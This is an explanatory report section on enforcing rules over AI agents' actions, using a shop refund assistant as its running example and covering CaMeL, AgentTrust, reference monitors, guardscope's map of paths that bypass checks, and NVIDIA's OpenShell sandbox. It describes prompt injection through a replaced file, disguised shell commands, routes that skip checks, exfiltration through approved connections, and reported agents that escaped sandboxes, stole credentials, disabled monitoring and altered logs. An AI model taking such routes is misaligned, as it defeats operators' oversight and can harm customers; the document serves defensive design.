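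Attacks succeeded in two of Randori's 1,296 attacked runs, both on the same task. In that task, the user asks the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a file, which the attacker has replaced. Garby and colleagues report that one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of this kind, and that CaMeL's creators consider it outside what the system is meant to prevent. Labels can't prevent this attack if the user has told the agent to follow the document. The operator can forbid such payments or have someone approve them. In the shop, an employee would have to approve them, since the customer may gain from the payment.

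*CaMeLoT*, another successor, extends what CaMeL can check by examining the plan before any tool runs. A monitor cannot look ahead, but a plan contains every possible path, so a program can verify that each one includes a required step. For example, a security team could require the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans that Nikolaou and colleagues had deliberately made unsafe, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This difference was expected because the researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express.

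For the shop, CaMeLoT could confirm that every path through the plan ends in a refund, but not that the payment system will accept the call. Six of the 28 CaMeL policies that Nikolaou and colleagues tried to reproduce also depend on facts unknown until the plan runs, so the checks during the run are still necessary.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies the design to groups of agents, points out a smaller drawback. The planning model writes code to process a tool's result before any result exists, so it needs an exact description of the result's format. Operators have to add this description for every tool, but only once.

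### Tools that accept commands or code

A call to `issue_refund` has a card field that a check can read. Other tools accept a single piece of text, such as a shell command, a database query or a program. A call to one of these names a permitted tool, but the text in its argument determines what the call does.

The same text still gets the same verdict every time, but there are countless ways to write a command with a given effect. The operator wants the verdict to depend only on the call's effect. For a refund, the effect follows directly from the order, the amount and the card. For a program, the check would have to work out from the text what the program will do, and by Rice's theorem no method can do this in every case.

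When a tool takes fixed arguments, different ways of writing the same call are easy to match. CaMeLoT uses each tool's declared list of arguments to match a call that names its arguments with one that gives the same values in order. Shell commands can be written in many more ways, some of which depend on files or settings that the check can't read.

AgentTrust, an open-source program that checks agents' commands, file operations and web requests before they run, handles part of this variation. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a normaliser that produces several versions of a command without running it, using nine kinds of text replacement, such as replacing a variable's name with its value. The program checks each version against 170 rules and uses the strictest verdict, so the normaliser can expose a danger without ever hiding one.

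Yang tested AgentTrust on 300 scenarios and then on another 630, about 95 of which contain disguised commands. On the first set, the rules gave the right verdict 95.0% of the time, with 2.3% false blocks and 5.4% missed violations. The table shows the results for the larger set.

| Check | Right verdict | False blocks | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple text patterns | 37.9% | 0% | 85.2% |
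| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 85.1% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| NeMo Guardrails input rail, with DeepSeek-V3 | 55.1% | 98.4% | 0% |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 95.4% | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| AgentTrust, rules and DeepSeek-V3 | 90.5% | 4.8% | 0.3% |

Without the normaliser, AgentTrust missed 15.7% of the 344 dangerous actions in this set (about 54), up from 6.4% (about 22) with it. On the first set, which contains few disguised commands, the normaliser made no difference.

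These figures are probably better than an operator would get on new commands. Yang wrote the program and labelled the first set himself. When a scenario in the larger set exposed a gap, he added a rule and kept the scenario in the test. He gives 96.7% as the headline accuracy for the larger set, but his comparison runs give 95.4%. The false-block figures, however, include allowed actions that AgentTrust let through with a warning, so it stopped at most 2.1% of allowed actions.

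Yang writes that AgentTrust beats the other checks on every measure, but DeepSeek-V3 alone missed far fewer dangerous actions. Its main drawback was that it took 1.3 seconds per action, compared with 2 milliseconds for the rules. Using the model and the rules together reduced missed violations to 0.3% but more than doubled the false blocks. The NeMo result is a poor guide to NeMo's checks on tool calls, because Yang adapted a rail meant for users' messages. The same model wrongly flagged only 3.2% of safe actions when he asked it directly, so the rail's prompt or set-up must have caused most of the false blocks.

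AgentTrust also looks for seven dangerous sequences of actions across a session. Turning this feature off did not change any results, but every scenario contained only one action, so the test could not show whether the feature works.

An operator can avoid most of these errors by offering only narrow tools. If the shop's assistant could issue refunds through a database command, a check like AgentTrust would have to recognise every command that sends money to the wrong card. A person whose command was blocked could reword it and try again, as with a text classifier. With `issue_refund`, the check needs only one comparison to tell whether the card is the right one.

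The drawback of narrow tools is that the assistant can do only what somebody has built a tool for. That is acceptable for a shop, where most requests are about orders, refunds and deliveries, but a coding assistant is useful largely because it can run commands nobody planned for. Its operator could still provide narrow tools for routine jobs, such as running the tests or installing a package from an approved list, and reserve the command tool for the rest. The command check would then handle fewer calls, and a person could review the ones it flags as doubtful. Yang advises operators to keep sandboxes and restricted credentials as well, so that a command the check misses can do less damage.

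## Actions that never reach the check

`check_refund` can stop only the refunds that the harness passes to it. Suppose the shop gives its assistant a tool for running small programs, so that it can work out delivery times. If those programs run on a machine that can reach the payment system, one of them could request a refund directly. The money would go out without an `issue_refund` call, so the check would never run.

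According to Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents*, agents that OpenAI was testing in 2026 escaped a restricted environment, then used software flaws and stolen credentials to reach the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The reference monitor

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examines how people with different security clearances could share one computer. It assumes that a malicious user may have a legitimate account and can write programs. As a defence, it proposes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user is authorised to do.

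The report makes three demands of the mechanism that does this:

- Every request has to go through it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The requirement that every request go through the check is called complete mediation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it as a design principle, along with fail-safe defaults, which means refusing anything not expressly permitted.

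Anderson allows a program to skip the monitor only if the program counts as part of the security mechanism and meets the other two demands itself. Suppose the shop's employees have an admin page that pays refunds without running `check_refund`. Keeping Rule 1 then depends partly on that page's code, so someone has to protect and test that code as carefully as the check.

Tampering can be indirect. If the assistant also has a tool that edits order records, it could change the card on the order and then refund the new card, and `check_refund` would pass the call. The agent must be unable to change the check's code, its rules, the records it relies on or the logs. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) cites audits which found that some agents had disabled monitoring and altered logs to hide their actions.

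`check_refund` easily meets the size requirement because an employee can read it in a minute. A model judge cannot meet it because nobody can test a model with billions of parameters on every conversation it might read. LeanGuard's proof addresses the same requirement for a larger rule system, but it covers only the program that evaluates the rules.

Anderson's example of a failure is a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware kept each program within its own area of memory, but suspended that limit while the operating system did work on the program's behalf, such as input and output. Treating the whole operating system as part of the monitor would not have solved the problem, because the operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

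### Fifteen paths and eight placements

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure how close current products come to complete mediation. They listed 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect. They worked from real harnesses, and two AI models proposed and reviewed candidates. The paths fall into nine families, including calls to tool servers, programs that the agent starts, direct network connections, work handed to another agent and tasks that run later. They then worked out which paths a check could cover from each of eight placements, counting no check as one of the eight.

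A gateway in this table is a separate program that relays calls from the harness to the tools. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs must go through it to open a file or a network connection.

| Placement | Paths checked, of 15 | What the check can read |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | nothing |
| Gateway for tool servers on the network | 1 | full content of the request |
| The same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1 | full content of the request |
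| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct connections blocked | 3 | full content of the request |
| The harness's own permission check | 5 | tool name, arguments, session |
| The harness's permission check and a gateway | 5 | all of the above |
| Rule engine inside the agent's process | 5 | argument values |
| Kernel | 13 | file paths, network addresses, process history |

The counts leave out paths whose coverage depends on how the operator sets up the system.

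Five paths escape every placement above the kernel:

- file and network operations that the harness carries out itself
- requests that another program on the same machine acts on or relays
- jobs handed to a scheduler
- programs that keep running after the call that started them has ended
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

A gateway in front of a harness that already checks permissions gives the operator more detail about some calls but covers no additional paths. The figure of five depends on definitions. Toyoda and colleagues say the model does make a tool call for the operations in the first item, but the harness then carries them out with no step where a permission check could inspect them. A harness that asked for permission at the tool call itself would arguably cover that path.

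A check in the kernel covers the most paths but gets the least information about each action. If the assistant's program contacts the payment service, the check can identify which program opened the connection and to what address, but not that the request is to charge $60 to card 4417. The kernel's records are also noisy because they include the activity of every other program on the machine. A gateway can read the order, the amount and the card, but only if the request passes through it.

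Based on the systems' documentation, Toyoda and colleagues place Progent, AgentSpec, CaMeL and NeMo Guardrails inside the agent's process, where a check covers five of the 15 paths. Progent and CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, but agents in that benchmark can act only through listed tools, so the results don't cover actions that bypass those tools.

### What the kernel recorded

A check's own log can't show what the check missed, so guardscope compares the log with a separate record from a kernel sensor. It runs a fixed set of 15 actions on a real harness, with no language model involved, so that every run is the same. Before measuring, it tries an action that the check must refuse, because a check that had not finished starting up would look like one that misses everything. It then sorts the actions into three groups: those the check evaluated, those that bypassed the check,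 and those that something else prevented, such as a blocked network.

Together, a gateway and the harness's permission check evaluated all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or read credentials, took effect without evaluation.

The kernel control, a program called ActPlane, evaluated seven of the 15 actions. It missed one network message and all seven tool calls. A kernel check could in principle cover these tool calls, but ActPlane does not watch the operations involved. Each set-up evaluated most of the actions the other missed, so together they should have missed only one, though nobody ran that combination.

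The 15 actions cover only four of the 15 paths. The rest of the table is based on analysis of the designs. An action also counts as checked whenever it goes through a check, even if the check makes the wrong decision, so a gateway that approved every refund to any card would get full credit for the refunds sent through it.

Most of these paths don't exist for the shop's original assistant, which can only look up orders, issue refunds and issue gift cards. Anderson similarly concluded in 1972 that existing computers could securely run a system that only let users make queries, but not one that let them write programs. If the shop adds a tool that runs code, the programs it starts open several of these paths. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) quotes NVIDIA's guidance, which calls application-level controls "insufficient" because the application can no longer monitor an action once it hands control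 to another program.

### Rule 2 in the payment service

A refund can be paid only through the shop's payment service, whatever path the request takes. A check there does not have to account for the other 14 paths, but it works only if no other program can move money.

NVIDIA's guidelines treat all model output as untrusted. They recommend placing this check beside the service and allowing only requests on an approved list. Any lasting change should go through fixed fields with strict limits on their values. Where possible, NVIDIA prefers that the model make no change. For example, the model could give the user a link to a prefilled form to correct and submit.

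For the shop, the developer can move `check_payout`, which adds up an order's refunds and gift cards, into the payment service:

```
function pay_out(request, login):
    if login may not request payouts:
        return REFUSE
    if check_payout(request, ledger) is not ALLOW:
        return REFUSE
    return bank.send(request, bank_key)
```

Suppose the shop has already refunded $60 on order 5120, and a second $60 payout would break the $100 limit.

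| Route of the second payout | Check in the harness | Payment service |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant calls `issue_refund` | denies it | receives no request |
| A program the assistant started contacts the service | doesn't run | refuses it |
| Another assistant, in the shop's phone app, issues a gift card | doesn't run | refuses it |
| An employee uses the admin page | doesn't run | refuses it |

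The last three rows hold only if nothing but the service can pay out. The bank key has to stay inside the service, and the assistant's credential must let it request payouts but not edit the ledger. Gift cards have to come from the same ledger as refunds. If a different company issues the shop's gift cards, the service will miss them unless that company reports each one before it becomes valid.

The service can also enforce Rule 1, because it has the details of the card used to pay for the order. To enforce Rule 3, it needs the shop's record of the customer's agreement.

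The check is still worth keeping in the harness because it can return an explanation of what the model should correct. NVIDIA, however, advises services to hide the reason for a refusal so that a user probing the system cannot learn what lies behind it. That seems excessive for a published refund rule, and in LeanGuard's tests, models recovered from denials more often when they received an explanation. Hiding the reason is more useful when the refusal itself would reveal something, such as the existence of another customer's order.

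### The user's permissions and the confused deputy

Checking each call against the logged-in user's permissions, as NVIDIA recommends, keeps a customer from using the assistant to open someone else's order.

According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, security specialists at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommended in September 2026 that systems apply the user's permissions when retrieving data. Records the user isn't allowed to see then never enter the model's context. The specialists write that "the model is never the control." Telling it to keep those records private would not be enough, because someone can talk it out of doing so.

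The AWS and SANS guidance calls denying tool calls by default the most critical design pattern for securing agents. A policy engine evaluates each call, and a person must approve high-impact actions however confident the system is. The guidance also advises against giving one agent access to sensitive data, contact with the outside world and exposure to untrusted content all at once. If an agent crosses a set threshold, the system should automatically suspend it, then revoke its credentials and block its outgoing connections.

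Help Net Security describes denial by default as the part that holds when the others fail. guardscope's results suggest a narrower claim, because denying tool calls by default does not stop an action that takes another path. Blocking connections and revoking credentials matter for those actions, but in the guidance, as reported, these measures take effect only after something has gone wrong. An operator can restrict the network from the start, as three of guardscope's placements do or could. Help Net Security gives no measurements of how well the recommended controls work.

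Limiting the assistant to the user's permissions protects other customers' orders, but it doesn't work for refunds, because customers have no right to take money from the shop's account. The assistant has to issue refunds with the shop's authority while acting on details that the customer supplies.

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy describes how a program in this position did damage at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers used a shared compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also collected statistics, so the company had given it permission to write files in the compiler's own directory, which also held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for the notes, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

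Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from both the customer and the company and could not specify which it was using. The customer did not have permission to overwrite the billing file, but the compiler did. An assistant that can refund any card has the same problem when a customer supplies the card number.

Hardy's remedy is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. The compiler would hold one ticket for its statistics file, and the customer would give the compiler another for her notes. Since the ticket both names the file and grants permission to write to it, the customer could not name a file she had no right to change.

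Similarly, when a customer opens a refund request, the shop's server could create a ticket for order 5120 that allows payment to the original card, up to what remains of the $100. The model would pass this ticket to the refund tool in place of a card number. The model would have no ticket for card 4417. The shop would still have to decide who gets a ticket, and an assistant with tickets for two orders could still use the wrong one.

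### OpenShell

A payment service protects payments, but a coding agent can also delete files or send private data to a stranger. For agents like this, NVIDIA offers OpenShell, open-source software that runs an agent in a sandbox and controls what it can reach. NVIDIA (2026) lists four parts:

- The gateway manages the sandboxes and their policies.
- The supervisor checks outgoing requests and controls the use of credentials.
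- The sandbox limits which files and processes the agent can reach.
- The policy prover checks that a policy stays within a ceiling set by the organisation.

The supervisor runs separately from the sandbox. Abdollahi and colleagues explain that a small program inside the sandbox intercepts each attempt to open a network connection and forwards it to the supervisor, which opens the connection itself if the policy allows it. An outer barrier blocks every other network route. The design aims to check all network traffic, including traffic from programs the agent started. The policy can distinguish between kinds of request, for example by letting an agent read from a service while blocking changes.

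According to NVIDIA's documentation, the agent works with placeholders instead of real credentials, and OpenShell substitutes the real ones only for approved destinations. An operator can change the network rules while the agent runs, but the limits on files and processes are fixed once the sandbox starts.

NVIDIA tested OpenShell in ten 30-minute sessions and two 2-hour sessions with agents that tried to gain write access to a protected code repository. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that an AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

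The fixed check caught the one mistake the model made, which is a good reason to have both. But the vendor ran the test itself, with one target and 12 sessions. If the sessions were independent, agents could still succeed in as many as 22% of sessions. Anderson argued that when a team of attackers fails to break into a system, all anyone can conclude is that its security is unknown.

*NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Lasso demonstrated several ways to get data out of OpenShell and NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running the OpenClaw agent inside OpenShell. The attacks used trusted tools and connections that the policy had approved. Lasso published its findings by May 2026, before NVIDIA launched the current platform in September, so some details may have changed. However, an agent that is allowed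 to send anything to an approved service may still be able to send data it shouldn't.

OpenShell also depends on keeping the supervisor isolated from the agent. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi and colleagues point out that agents have escaped from both containers and virtual machines, and that an agent that takes over the supervisor can bypass its policy. So they moved OpenShell's supervisor into a separate virtual machine, which the processor's hardware isolates from the agent and the host computer. The policy should then apply even if the agent controls its entire operating system. NVIDIA's own second barrier is Sentry, which monitors agents from separate hardware and can quarantine them. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) notes that Sentry needs supported equipment. NVIDIA says the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but nobody has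 tested that claim.

Even perfect isolation would not enforce the shop's rules. Airlock's guarantees exclude misuse of services the agent is allowed to contact, such as the payment service. If the policy lets the assistant request refunds, a refund to the wrong card will pass through the sandbox, and only the payment service or a check on the call can block it.

### What the restrictions cost

Setting up these controls takes work that many users skip. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents, reports from what it calls anecdotal evidence that most people who use such agents run no sandbox. In IT Brew's *Can new tools help organizations lock down “rogue” AI agents?*, Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, says he expects integrating tools like OpenShell to mean "a lot more work". Some controls are also fragile. Toyoda and colleagues could load ActPlane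 on only one of the three kernel versions they tried.

AWS and SANS advise collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the monitoring alarms, starting with the riskiest agents. These agents therefore run for at least a month before their alarms are tuned.

Stronger isolation can slow an agent down. In Abdollahi and colleagues' prototype, data moved between the agent and the supervisor at 30% to 49% of the speed it reached when both shared a virtual machine. They measured this on a development board that only approximates the intended hardware. They expect the slowdown to matter little for typical tasks, which rarely move much data.

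Permissions also tend to be coarser than the rules they are supposed to enforce. Tymshare's compiler needed to write one file and got permission for a whole directory. Every time Hardy's colleagues added a restriction, they broke other programs that legitimately needed access. By the end, the conditions for opening a file contained fourteen logical operators.

The shop could face the same choice with its bank. If the bank's keys allow either all refunds or none, the shop has to build its own service to enforce the $100 limit, or give the assistant no key and have employees pay every refund. Similarly, if a coding agent under a strict network policy needs a package from a site that nobody has approved yet, it has to wait for someone to approve the site or do without the package.

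No published test of these systems gives a rate for such false blocks. NVIDIA's 12 sessions, as reported, measured whether agents could reach the repository, and guardscope measures which actions a check sees. An operator who wants to know how much legitimate work a sandbox will block can first run it in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, if the product has one, and have the agent's users review the list.
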